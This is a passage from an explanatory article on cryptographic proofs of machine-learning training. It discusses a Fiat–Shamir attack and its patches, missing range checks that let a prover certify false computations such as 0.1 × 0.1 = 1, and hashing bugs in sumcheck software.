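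The researchers warned the company, Polyhedra, which quickly released a patch they had suggested. A month later, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another. Both fixes require the program being checked to be simpler than the hash function, so that it cannot contain the code for computing the challenges. Rothblum cautioned that stopping this attack doesn't rule out others. Cryptographers disagree about the danger. Justin Thaler thinks users are unlikely to choose a program that contains such code, while Ran Canetti thinks an attacker could slip it in when adapting a complicated program to another system.

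For proofs of training, the danger depends on who writes the program. A public training algorithm leaves little room for hidden code, but a scheme that accepts any executable from the trainer gives the trainer an opportunity to hide some. The repairs may also be difficult to apply. A training step for a deep network is a long computation, and the hash function would have to be an even longer one. The repairs also conflict with systems that fold proofs together, such as Kaizen, because each new proof includes a check of the previous one, and that check normally computes the hash, which the repairs don't allow.

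### Errors in the encoding

Xia and colleagues note that a valid proof certifies the encoded relation, the equations the designers wrote down. If those equations allow more than the training algorithm does, a prover can take a false training step and still produce a valid proof, even though the proof system is sound.

Rounding is an easy place to make such a mistake. In units of 1/65,536, multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives 6,554² = 42,954,916, which the program has to divide by 65,536. Division is awkward to express with equations, so the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r that satisfy

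42,954,916 = 65,536 · q + r

The correct quotient is q = 655 and the correct remainder is r = 28,836. The equations must also require r to be between 0 and 65,535. Without this requirement, the prover can claim q = 65,536, which represents 1.0, and make up the difference with a large negative r. The equations accept this r because negative numbers are valid values modulo a prime. The verifier would then accept a proof that 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. A prover with the same freedom in the weight update could go from random weights to a stolen model in a single step.

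Thaler is more worried about bugs in Fiat–Shamir software than about the 2025 attack. In a sumcheck, the prover has to hash the polynomial g before learning the challenge r. If the software leaves g out of the hash, the prover can learn r before choosing g. A cheater can then choose a false g that satisfies g(0) + g(1) = S and also has the true value at r, and every later round will pass.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal either mistake, because honest values satisfy the missing conditions anyway and honest proofs pass. The error shows only when someone reads the equations closely or tries to cheat.
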